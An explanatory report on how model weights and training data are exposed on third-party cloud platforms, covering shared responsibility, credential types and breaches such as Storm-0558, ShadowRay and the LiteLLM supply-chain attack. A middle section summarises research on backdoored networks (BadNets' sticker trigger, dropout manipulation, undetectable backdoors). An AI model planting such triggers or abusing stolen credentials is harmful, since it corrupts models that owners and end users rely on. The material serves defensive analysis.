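# Trust in third-party cloud platforms for training and hosting machine learning models: credential theft and what it exposes

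## What a model owner hands to a cloud platform

A machine learning model consists of an architecture, which describes a long sequence of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that those calculations use. During training, a program repeatedly runs example data through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model.

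Large models need specialised processors, which smaller developers often cannot get or afford, as Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues note in *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024). These developers rent processors from a cloud provider instead. The model owner then leaves its data and weights on the provider's machines, which the provider often rents from a sub-provider. End users type questions into the product the model owner has built. The model stays secret and correct only as long as the provider's systems work as promised and no stranger obtains a credential (a password, key, token or certificate) that those systems accept.

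### One model, from upload to logs

A software firm might want a model to answer support questions. Training one from scratch would cost too much, so the firm picks an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tunes it by continuing its training on the firm's own past conversations. It might do this at Fireworks AI, an American start-up that trains and runs open models for other companies, or with Amazon SageMaker AI, the training service of Amazon Web Services (AWS).

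The firm first prepares its data, which in a Fireworks AI tutorial is a JSONL file (plain text with one example per line). Each example contains a whole conversation and descriptions of any functions in the firm's software that the model may call, such as one that looks up a car's specifications. The file therefore reveals something about the firm's internal systems as well as what its customers asked. In the standard arrangement, according to Fireworks AI's *Secure Training*, the uploaded file goes to Google Cloud Storage, and Fireworks keeps only a link to it in its own database. The file stays in storage until the firm deletes it. Google is the sub-provider, and the firm may have no contract with it. AWS has its customers save the dataset to S3, Amazon's storage service, usually in a bucket (a named storage area) under their own account.

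The training job comes next. The platform starts one or more machines, loads the training program and copies the data across. AWS's *Train a Model with Amazon SageMaker* explains that SageMaker runs the program in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs, on computers that AWS manages. While the job runs, the data and the weights normally sit in the machine's memory in readable form. The machine also tends to hold credentials, because the program has to fetch data and save results. *Becoming the trainer*, by Brett Hawkins of IBM X-Force Red, a team hired to attack its clients' systems, reports that environment variables on these machines (settings a program receives when it starts) frequently include credentials for other parts of the training infrastructure. Notebooks, interactive documents where data scientists write and run training code, can contain credentials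 too.

A crash could erase days of work, so the platform saves checkpoints during training. AWS's *Checkpoints in Amazon SageMaker AI* defines these as snapshots of the model from which training can restart. SageMaker writes them to S3 and keeps the bucket synchronized with the job, according to AWS's *Enable checkpointing*. Fireworks keeps intermediate checkpoints for 30 days, or less if the customer asks. A checkpoint from late in a run is equivalent to the finished model for most purposes. Storage may still hold several usable copies weeks after the job, and protecting only the final file leaves the others exposed.

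The form of the final file depends on the platform. In another Fireworks AI tutorial, the fine-tuning job produces a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that the platform applies on top of the open model. Since anyone can download the open model, the adapter is the only secret part. SageMaker instead packs everything the training program saved as its final model into one compressed file and copies it to an S3 location the owner chose, as AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Processes Training Output* describes. Larger teams add a model registry, which Hawkins distinguishes from artifact storage. The storage holds the weights and metadata from every training run, while the registry tracks the versions that are candidates for production, typically the best ones. An intruder can use the registry to see which of several hundred files is worth taking.

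To run the model, the platform loads a copy of the weights into the memory of its serving machines and opens an endpoint, a network address where the firm's product sends prompts and receives answers. Providers differ in how much of this traffic they keep. For open models, Fireworks AI promises in *Zero data retention* to hold prompts and answers only in volatile memory, for the length of the request or for several minutes if caching is on, and to log only metadata such as the length of a request. The exceptions are the batch service, which needs stored datasets, and the Responses API, which stores whole conversations for up to 30 days unless the customer switches this off. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, though some customers can get approval to have their content left out. It keeps the records of fine-tuning jobs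 until the customer deletes them.

A customer can hold some of this back. Fireworks has a training mode that reads the dataset from the customer's own bucket and keeps no copy. In another mode, the customer runs the training loop and sends the data in small batches of numbers, which Fireworks discards after each step. The numbers encode the text, so Fireworks still receives the content. In every mode, Fireworks retains checkpoints and job logs. The owner can keep the dataset file off the platform but not the weights, because the platform computes them. In a separate security overview, Fireworks AI promises that sensitive training data "never persists on our platform". This matches these two modes but not the standard one, where the dataset stays in storage until the customer removes it.

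### Layers, parties and duties

This life cycle runs on a stack of layers. The bottom layer is hardware. The next layer consists of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine, and containers, which share one operating system. Storage is usually a separate service. Account holders use the management interface, which consists of a web console and a programming interface, to start machines, open storage and grant permissions. The top layer is the AI platform, with its training jobs, registry and endpoints.

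Cloud providers divide security work with their customers by layer and call this "shared responsibility". AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. For instance, AWS must fix flaws in the infrastructure, while the customer must use the tools AWS supplies to set who may read its stored files. The division depends on what the customer rents. The customer installs operating system security updates on a rented virtual machine, but AWS installs them for a storage service like S3.

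Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI has three layers (platform, application and usage) and puts the safeguarding of weights and training data in the platform layer. Microsoft generally assigns responsibility for a task to whoever performs it. A firm that uses a managed platform therefore hands the provider much of the job of guarding its weights, although it still decides which of its own staff and programs get access. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a longer scheme in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) and noted that AWS had not yet published a version for AI.

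The table combines the AWS and CoSAI divisions for the two commonest arrangements.

| Layer | Model owner rents a virtual machine | Model owner uses a managed AI platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Provider | Provider, or its sub-provider |
| Virtual machine or container | Provider runs the host; owner maintains the system inside | Provider |
| Storage | Provider runs it; owner sets who can read and write | The same, or the provider keeps the files in its own account |
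| Management interface | Provider runs it; owner hands out permissions | Provider runs it; owner hands out permissions |
| AI platform | Owner builds and runs it | Provider |

CoSAI's guiding principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, but its summary matrix makes that party hard to identify for the AI platform layer of a rented machine. The matrix marks this layer as "customer-owned" in the customer's row and "provider-managed" in the provider's row. The table above follows the detailed descriptions in CoSAI's appendix, which are clearer.

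These schemes also work best with few parties, and real arrangements have more. On 24 October 2026 attackers entered Fireworks AI's development systems through an outside cloud company that hosted some of its machines. Inc. Russia, citing company statements, reports that the attackers reached data including model weights and datasets, and that Uber, a Fireworks customer, was notifying almost 150,000 drivers that their personal details had been stolen. The breach involved a sub-provider, a provider, a model owner and drivers who had probably never heard of Fireworks.

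### Identity, permission and encryption

A request must pass two checks to reach a stored model. The first is authentication, which *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) defines as verifying who is asking. The second is authorisation, which determines what that identity may do.

The Fireworks mode that reads from a customer's own bucket uses both checks. If the bucket is on AWS, Fireworks presents a short-lived token, issued by Google, each time it calls AWS. To authenticate Fireworks, AWS checks that Google issued the token, that the token names the expected Fireworks identity and that it carries the customer's Fireworks account number. A rule that the customer wrote then determines whether that identity may read the bucket. If the customer deletes the rule after the job, Fireworks can still authenticate but can't read the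 data. The arrangement is looser if the bucket is on Google's cloud, because the customer grants access directly to a Fireworks account and the token has no customer number to check.

Programs make much of the traffic involved in training and hosting a model, using machine identities that cloud platforms call service accounts. Many of these programs get their permissions through a role, a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a task. AWS's *Train a Model* explains that a SageMaker training job uses a role to read and write files in S3 on the owner's behalf. The job needs permission to read the dataset and write the model, so an intruder who controls the machine during the job can usually do both.

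Encryption adds further protection, but how much depends on where the data is. Luqman and colleagues distinguish between data at rest, which is in storage; data in transit, which is moving across a network; and data in use, which is in a machine's memory while a program works on it. Fireworks AI says it encrypts data at rest with AES-256 and data in transit with TLS 1.2 or later, both standard methods. Data in use is harder to protect because ordinary processors compute on unencrypted data, but special hardware can shield it even from the machine's operator, an approach called confidential computing.

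Encryption at rest protects data on a stolen disk but does little against a stolen credential, because the storage service normally decrypts a file for any request that passes authentication and authorisation. Fireworks lets customers supply their own encryption key for datasets and checkpoints and withdraw it at any time, after which Fireworks can no longer decrypt them. This is useful once a customer knows of a breach, but Fireworks' systems continue to decrypt the files until the customer withdraws the key.

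### To run, to copy, to change

Permissions on cloud platforms come in hundreds of varieties, but for a model three matter most.

Permission to run a model lets the holder send it inputs and read its outputs, as every customer of a commercial chatbot can. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a key in a public code repository. *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025) reports that the key could query at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, some of which appeared to have been trained on SpaceX and Tesla data. Requests made with the key carried the employee's identity. GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked keys, alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

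Anyone with permission to copy a model can read its weights file and run the model on other machines, where the provider can neither see nor stop this use. Hawkins shows that on SageMaker, read-only access to the storage and the registry is enough to copy a model.

Permission to change a model means write access to its stored weights. Hawkins needed more rights for this than for copying them. Someone with write access to the training data can also change the model, though more slowly, because the next training run will learn from the altered data. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) therefore tell Microsoft's engineers to treat training data stores, and the systems that host them, as possible targets.

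An endpoint usually grants only the first of these permissions. The other two apply to the storage behind it, which holds the checkpoints, adapters and final files.

### Who the attacker is

A threat model states who might attack, what they can already do at the start, and which parts of the system the defender trusts. Chrapek and colleagues set out a strict one for firms such as banks and hospitals that run models in the cloud. In it, the model owner trusts only the hardware. The attackers they consider are eavesdroppers after weights or prompts, such as a rogue system administrator or another customer on the same system; saboteurs who tamper with the weights; and the cloud company itself, which might secretly swap in a cheaper version of the model or train on the customer's data in breach of contract.

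From here on, the only attacker is an outsider who holds a valid credential belonging to an employee or service of the model owner, the provider or a sub-provider. The provider is honest, and the hardware works as its maker describes.

Recent breaches prompted this choice. Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open models, reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder reached several credentials that its own services used. In early October 2026, Fireworks AI disclosed that hackers had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

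The narrower attacker is fairly similar to Chrapek and colleagues' rogue administrator. Someone with an administrator's credential can do nearly everything over the network that the administrator can, but lacks physical access, so a defence that works against a rogue administrator should mostly work against this attacker too. Marshall and colleagues list, among their example attacks, a machine learning provider that plants a hidden bypass in a customer's model. Even if the provider is honest, an outsider with write access to its model storage could do the same.

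## Trust in a provider: what is relied on and why it is hard to check

In security, "trust" means dependence more than confidence. A model owner trusts a provider on some point when a failure there would break the secrecy or correctness of the model and the owner can't check what the provider does. For example, Fireworks AI has a training mode that reads a dataset from the customer's own bucket and keeps no copy. If the bucket logs each access, the customer can see that Fireworks read the file. But the customer can't see whether a copy remains on a Fireworks machine, so it trusts Fireworks on that point.

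Trustworthiness is how likely a provider is to honor its commitments and keep intruders out. Owners who need a provider's processors often trust it even though they can only guess at its trustworthiness. Contractual assurance is distinct from both trust and trustworthiness. A contract can oblige a provider to delete data, report breaches and pay damages, which gives it a reason to take care. But the penalties apply only to breaches that someone discovers, and paying damages does not recover weights that an outsider has copied.

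The trusted computing base is the set of components that must all work correctly for security to hold. For a model on a rented machine, it includes every layer the provider runs, from the hardware to the management interface, as well as the system that issues and checks credentials. Any credential that can control one of these components also belongs in the set, although traditional definitions include only hardware and software. A cable between two data centres can be left out if the data is encrypted, because someone who taps the cable can't read the data. Much of security engineering involves removing components from the set in this way. In Chrapek and colleagues' threat model, the owner trusts only the hardware, which is close to the smallest possible set.

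### Four kinds of provider

An honest provider does what it promised and keeps intruders out. A curious provider (cryptographers say "honest but curious") runs every job correctly but reads what passes through its machines, perhaps to learn what its customers are building. A malicious provider is also willing to change results. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) mentions a start-up that sued Tencent Cloud in 2019, accusing it of degrading the start-up's model. An honest but compromised provider has good intentions but has been broken into.

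*Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) gives two cases in which a model owner should treat a cloud platform as untrusted. In the first, the provider itself manipulates the training data or the model. In the second, the provider is honest, but another customer intercepts traffic to steal the trained network, alter it or disturb its training.

An intruder who compromises an honest provider can do nearly everything a malicious provider could, because a computer carries out any command with the right permissions, whatever the sender's motives. An owner who is sure of its provider's good faith should therefore still work out what a malicious provider could do. However, an intruder has only the permissions that the stolen credentials carry, and the provider's staff will shut the intruder out if they notice. A malicious provider can falsify its own logs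 and lie to customers for years, but unlike an intruder, it has a business to lose.

### The dishonest trainer in research

Much of the research on malicious providers considers a dishonest trainer. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who sends a network's architecture and training data to a trainer and gets weights back. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so they hold back some examples and accept the weights only if the network's accuracy on those examples is at least as high as they require.

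The attacker wants the network to pass this test but give wrong answers whenever an input carries a secret trigger. The test can't reveal this behaviour because none of the held-back examples contains the trigger. The user has fixed the architecture, so the attacker can't add a trigger detector to it and has to encode the detector in the weights.

Gu and colleagues trained such networks on photographs of American traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. A network without a backdoor classified 90.0% of ordinary signs correctly. Three backdoored networks, each trained with a different sticker design, scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. They misclassified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit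 sign with 95% confidence.

The backdoored network with the lowest overall score recognised only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the clean network, so a user who tested each type of sign separately might have become suspicious. The same test would have been much less useful for detecting the other two backdoored networks. Later theoretical work constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

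A backdoor can also outlast further training, so fine-tuning a model that someone else trained may not remove it. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored network for American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker.

Yuan and colleagues asked how much harm an attacker could do with far less control. Their attack targets dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on a few. The attacker can only choose which units to switch off. The share must match the user's setting, and every output must be one that normal dropout could have produced. A user who logged all the inputs and outputs would find nothing wrong, because any selection could have come up by chance.

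In their most telling experiment, Yuan and colleagues attacked the apple class in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They measured precision, the share of pictures labelled as apples that were apples. It was 81.7% with honest training and 47.1% after the attack, while accuracy over all classes was 60.9% with honest training and 61.2% after the attack. These figures compare the best of five attacked runs with the average of five honest ones, which makes the attack look more effective. Yuan and colleagues point out, however, that a real attacker could also train several times and keep the best result. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the same attack reduced precision by only about two percentage points.

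The attack would not show up in a check of overall accuracy, but an owner who measured precision for each class would notice a fall as large as the one for apples. To evade that check, the attacker would have to settle for less damage. Both studies used small image classifiers, and neither tampered with a real provider's service. Their percentages are less informative than their set-up, in which the owner sees the finished model and perhaps some logs, both of which many different training processes could have produced.

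Gu and colleagues conclude that customers should take care to choose a trustworthy provider. This helps protect against a malicious provider, but less against an intruder at an honest one. Yuan and colleagues count hackers and rogue employees among the possible attackers. They also note that the training server need not be malicious, since a corrupted copy of the dropout software is enough to carry out the attack.

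### From machines to credentials

The reasons for worrying about credentials in particular fit into a short argument:

1. To train or serve a model, the provider's machines must hold it in usable form.
2. Whoever administers those machines can therefore read or change it.
3. Systems check credentials and can't tell who is holding them.

The owner therefore relies on every credential with this power over the machines, including those at sub-providers. Each premise has a serious objection to it.

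Confidential computing uses hardware that shields memory from the operator and can sign a statement of which code is running (attestation). The machines still hold a usable model, because the readable weights exist inside that memory, but an administrator can't necessarily get at them. Khalid and colleagues also list encryption schemes such as CryptoNets, which runs a network on encrypted data. With a scheme like that, the machines would not have to hold a usable model at all. However, it multiplies the amount of computation, and ordinary training on Fireworks AI or SageMaker doesn't use it.

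Providers can point to internal controls that limit administrators' access. An engineer may have to request access for a limited time, give a reason and leave a record. Some cloud companies also wait for the customer's approval before support staff open its data. These controls reduce the number of people who can normally reach a model. But the controls are themselves software, so the customer still has to trust whoever administers them. Customer approval applies only to access by the provider's staff, so it doesn't stop an intruder who has the credential of a customer's employee or training job.

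Systems can't tell who holds a bearer credential, because it works for anyone with a copy. A bound credential works only together with a secret that stays on a particular device, or only for a particular request or session. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major cyber incidents, recommends that all cloud providers use bound credentials.

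Binding stops an intruder from copying a token (a credential that a system issues after a successful login) and using it elsewhere, but it doesn't help if the intruder controls the device itself. The Board describes a case at Microsoft, which acquired Affirmed Networks, a maker of network technology, in 2020 and gave an Affirmed engineer credentials for its corporate network. Microsoft believes that hackers had already compromised the engineer's device. They captured a token and used it to log in to the network as the engineer. Binding would have stopped them from using the token on another machine, but they could still have worked through the engineer's device.

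Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action is a stronger defence, because one stolen credential is no longer enough. It works for rare actions by people, such as changing who may read a storage area. It is impractical for machine identities, because a serving machine may have to load weights at any hour when demand rises, and two engineers would have to be available to approve each load.

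The objections show that an owner can reduce the number of credentials it relies on, which can greatly affect the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 credentials can each open a model's storage and that each has a one in a thousand chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 100 credentials, it would be about 10%. Real thefts tend to cluster, since an intruder who finds one credential often finds several in the same place. Clustering makes a year without theft more likely than this calculation suggests, but makes a theft worse when it happens.

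The owner usually knows neither number. The support firm can list its own employees' accounts, but it can't list the employees and programs at Fireworks AI that can open its adapter, or those at Google that can open the underlying storage.

### The stolen Microsoft key

The best-documented case in which a provider's own credential exposed its customers' data involved email. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to the Chinese government, read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

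The Cyber Safety Review Board traced the intrusion to a signing key. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token signed with a secret key, and the email service accepts tokens with a valid signature. Anyone with the key can produce a token in any user's name, without a password. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped altogether that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for old keys still in use.

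A consumer key should have given access only to consumer mailboxes. Because of a separate flaw, Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for businesses and governments, also accepted tokens signed with it. The Board concluded that the key and the flaw together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". Microsoft believes the group limited itself to selected targets to avoid detection, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how many accounts the group could have accessed.

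The State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice the breach, when one of the alert rules its security team had written raised an alarm in mid-June. The rules used a detailed log of mailbox access that came with the department's premium licence. The Commerce Department had no such licence and learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft then switched on the detailed log for Commerce but couldn't supply past entries, because it had never collected them. According to the Board, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Nearly all of its customers therefore had no way to check Microsoft's conduct, even in hindsight.

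Microsoft doesn't know how the key got out. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 the company published the one it considered most probable, that the key had ended up in a file saved after a system crash. Soon afterwards it realised that it had found no such file containing the key, but it didn't correct the public account until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. For those six months, customers who wanted to judge the risk of staying with Microsoft had to rely on a mistaken explanation.

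The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, partly because other providers already had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google told the Board that it records credentials in a database when it issues them, as far as its systems allow, so that it can recognise one it never issued. Oracle's cloud requires a separate pair of keys for each customer, which limits what one stolen key can open. These accounts come from the companies themselves, but a model owner can draw on them to ask a provider, before signing, how many customers one key serves, how often it replaces keys, and whether it would notice a forged token.

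The Board found that the signing key Storm-0558 stole could also have given the group access to other Microsoft cloud applications and to other companies' applications that accepted the key's signature. Nobody has reported that Storm-0558 took any models. But cloud platforms protect model storage with similar identity systems, so a stolen signing key could plausibly expose weights in the same way. How many customers' weights it exposed would depend on how narrowly the provider had limited the key.

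### Self-hosting or outsourcing

A model owner might run its own systems instead of relying on a provider. The usual objection is that most organisations are worse at security than a large cloud provider. Attacks on Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over a group of machines called a cluster, give this objection some support. Ray accepts jobs without requiring a credential. Its maintainers consider this safe because they intend Ray only for closed networks, but many users connect it to the internet anyway.

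On 26 March 2024 the firm Oligo Security disclosed that attackers were exploiting this, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The think tank R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* describes it as reportedly the first observed attack campaign against AI workloads. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, dates it from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education and biopharma among the sectors hit. The news site SecurityWeek, citing Oligo's findings, reported that hundreds of clusters had been hacked. The attackers took database credentials, login keys for other machines, and tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software on most clusters, so they seem to have wanted computing power at least as much as models.

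A second campaign used the same weakness. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, also published by Oligo, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first discovery. Oligo confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys set up by researchers to attract attackers. On one server, the intruders could reach 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that database credentials were stolen, but say only that the attackers could have stolen models. Oligo sells protection against such attacks and so has a reason to stress the danger, but the screenshots and attack records it published are strong evidence that the campaign took place.

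The victims of these attacks all managed their AI software themselves. Many of the exposed clusters ran on rented cloud machines, so the attacks don't show that owning the hardware is dangerous. Anyscale, which develops Ray, also sells it as a managed service, and Lumelsky and Elbaz note that the 2025 campaign did not involve that service. This is a fairly direct point in favour of outsourcing, because the same software appears to have been safer when its developer ran it. ShadowRay proves that many organisations get a basic setting wrong, but it doesn't prove that self-hosting is usually less safe, because nobody has published the share of self-managed clusters breached each year or a comparable figure for managed platforms.

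Outsourcing concentrates risk. Let q be the yearly chance that an owner suffers a breach on systems it runs itself, and p the yearly chance of a breach at the provider that exposes all of its N customers. Outsourcing is safer for a single owner if p is smaller than q. The expected number of victims per year is pN with the provider and qN without it, so outsourcing also lowers the expected number of victims if p is smaller than q, although with the provider all the losses come at once.

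This comparison is flawed because p depends on N. Each additional customer makes the provider a more rewarding target and may attract attackers who would not have attacked a single firm. The Board similarly describes the cloud as a high-value target because so many organisations rely on it.

The larger risk therefore depends on who would want the model. The ShadowRay attackers scanned the internet and took whatever was open. A firm with an ordinary customer-support model mainly has to worry about attackers like these, and a competent provider will probably protect it better than its own small team could. Storm-0558 could open almost any mailbox and chose to target diplomats. An owner whose weights would interest a government has to assume that someone will make a similar effort against its provider. Running its own systems would at least remove the risk of stolen provider credentials, but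 only an owner with a strong security team should expect to benefit.

The case for outsourcing also assumes that the provider has better security staff than the customer. That is easy to believe of Google or Amazon, but less obvious for a young company that itself rents machines from others. Fireworks AI, for example, suffered two breaches within weeks.

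## Credentials: what they prove and how they are stolen

The hackers who opened Fireworks AI customers' accounts in autumn 2026 used the company's own internal credentials, which its systems accepted as they would have from an employee. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, but the system can verify only that the sender holds a secret or can produce a signature that requires it. The check doesn't cover intent, so an engineer who copies a model to sell it passes as easily as one who is making a backup.

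Most credentials on cloud platforms, including some that look safer, are bearer credentials, which anyone with a copy can use. A program with an AWS access key signs each request with the secret part of the key and never sends that secret over the network, but a thief who copies the secret from the program's settings can sign requests too. A key resists copying only if it stays inside a chip that produces the signatures.

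### Six kinds of credential

People log in with passwords. The service then issues a session token, which the browser stores (usually in a cookie) and sends with every later request. An API key is a long string that a customer's program sends when it calls a service such as a hosted language model. An OAuth grant lets an outside application act in a user's account without the password. The user approves the application once, and it receives its own tokens. A machine-identity key lets a program log in as a service account. The cloud platform issues a temporary role credential when a person or program takes on a role, and the credential expires automatically.

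| Credential | Who holds it | Typical lifetime | Does a copy work elsewhere? | How to revoke it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password | A person | Until changed, often years | Yes, unless login also requires a second factor | Change it, and end open sessions too |
| Session token | A browser or app, after login | Hours to weeks | Usually | End the session on the server |
| API key | A customer's program | Often unlimited | Usually | Delete the key |
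| OAuth grant | An outside application | Access tokens last about an hour, but the application can often renew them for months | Usually | The user or an administrator withdraws the application's access |
| Machine-identity key | A program or server | Often unlimited | Yes, unless a chip holds the key | Delete or disable the key |
| Temporary role credential | A person or program using a role | Minutes to hours | Usually, until it expires | Wait for expiry, or block the role's current sessions |

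A long-lived key can also gain access to more services after it is issued. Google used to say that its API keys for services such as Maps were safe to put in public web pages. Totten (2026), in *3,000 Google API Keys Just Got a Lot More Dangerous*, reports that when a project switched on Google's Gemini models, its existing keys gained access to them. The security firm Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys on the open internet, where developers had deliberately published them under Google's earlier guidance.

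### Why a second factor does not stop a stolen session

Multi-factor login requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. But once the user has passed both checks, the service issues a session token and then accepts that token alone. A thief who copies the token from the browser can therefore use the session without passing either check. OAuth grants have the same weakness, since the user passes the second check once, when approving the application, and the application's tokens then work without the user.

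Session tokens expire, but a thief can sometimes use one to create a longer-lasting credential. *August 2026 Security Vulnerability* (Al-Sakran, 2026) describes an intrusion at Metabase, which hosts data-analysis software. Someone obtained a valid session ID, apparently through a previously unknown flaw, and someone using the same internet address created API keys on two customers' systems. Metabase learned of this from a customer who noticed a key created outside working hours. Services can make this harder by asking for the second factor again before issuing a new key.

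### Employees, customers and machines

A customer's credential should give access only to that customer's account. If a thief steals the Fireworks AI key of the support firm from the earlier example, the thief can query the firm's model but not anyone else's. A machine credential gives access to whatever the program using it needs. A training job may need only a single dataset, while the system that schedules all the jobs may need every customer's files.

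A provider employee's credential is usually the most powerful kind because staff maintain systems that hold many customers' files. Administrators can also grant permissions and issue credentials, so a thief with an administrator's access may be able to create more ways in. The customer can't see or revoke an employee's credential. But many employees can't open customer data at all, and some machine credentials are also very powerful. Storm-0558, for example, stole a signing key from Microsoft that could be used to impersonate almost any email user.

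### Malware and an outside app

Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed in April that an intruder had read some of its customers' environment variables. The intrusion began at Context.ai, a small maker of AI office tools. According to a Context.ai statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's product with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its settings appear to have let the employee grant these permissions.

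The attacker appears to have used a stolen OAuth token from Context.ai to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's email and document system. The attacker then moved from the employee's Google account to the employee's Vercel account, and from there to internal systems that could decrypt customers' variables. The attacker read variables that customers had not marked "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading a value after it is saved. These unmarked variables could still hold a database password or a key for an AI service. Vercel warned customers that deleting their accounts would not help, because the stolen secrets could still give access to other systems.

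How the token left Context.ai is less certain. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reports that an infostealer called Lumma infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February. Infostealers are malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens and sends them to the attacker. The computer's browser history showed searches for cheats for the game Roblox, which are a common source of such malware. Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that this infection started the breach, partly because its database contains no other infection at Context.ai. But no such database is complete, and Hudson Rock has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells access to the database.

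Context.ai disclosed an intrusion into its AWS systems in March but, according to The Stack (2026), had not publicly explained how the intruder first got in. The security company Trend Micro (2026) lists the February infection as confirmed, but the step from the infected computer to the AWS systems remains an inference. Trend Micro also observes that intrusions through OAuth rarely set off alarms, because the intruder uses permissions that a real user granted.

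### A poisoned dependency

Most programs install packages that other people wrote, called dependencies, and a dependency's code runs with the access of the program that installed it. The machines that build and publish software are attractive targets because they install many dependencies and hold publishing credentials.

Trivy is a free tool that searches software for known security flaws. Its maker, Aqua Security, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers stole an access token from Trivy's build system in late February. On 19 March they published a version of Trivy that collected credentials while still running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The malicious code contains the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua Security finds the group's involvement plausible but warns that the name could be a false flag.

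LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes a company's requests to different AI models and often stores the keys for all of them, was one of the projects that installed Trivy automatically. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the compromised scanner gave the attackers LiteLLM's tokens for publishing on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. These versions were available for about 40 minutes and searched for environment variables, cloud credentials and database passwords, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image specifies the exact version of each dependency and so did not install the new release.

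The stolen data surfaced in August. Hudson Rock obtained a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files and linked 118,829 of them, each a snapshot from a build machine, to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security firm, counted nearly 2,500 organisations in a dataset of about 434,000 files. The two datasets are so close in size that they may well be copies of the same stolen files. If so, CloudSEK's count supports the method of counting more than it supports the data itself.

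Both firms counted organisations whose secrets appear in the files, and CloudSEK stressed that this means exposure, not confirmed breaches. The counts could also be too high or too low. One snapshot carried an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM but came from a subsidiary's systems, and many files contain passwords with no sign of whose they are. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, provided some evidence that the danger was real. A large American technology company told him that it had replaced all its exposed credentials. Its disclosure policy allowed testing, so he tried them about five months after the theft, and almost every one still worked.

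### Keys in public code

Developers sometimes leave a key in code they publish, as the xAI employee did in 2025. Removing the key from the current version still leaves it exposed, because sites such as GitHub also keep earlier versions.

In 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz looked for such leaks at the companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found at least one verified leak at 65% of the companies, excluding the few with no presence on GitHub. "Verified" in this field usually means that someone checked that the secret worked. Wiz searched full version histories, deleted copies of projects and employees' personal accounts. One company with a leak had no public projects of its own and only 14 members on GitHub. At another, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 private models, and employees' keys for a service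 that records training runs exposed the training data of many more private models.

The 65% therefore measures how many of these companies had a secret that a skilled searcher could find, not how many were broken into. A key to a test account counts as much as a token for 1,000 models. Wiz sells protection against leaks, but its findings are hard to dismiss as marketing because it names ElevenLabs and LangChain as companies that fixed what it reported. Nearly half of its warnings did not reach the company or got no reply.

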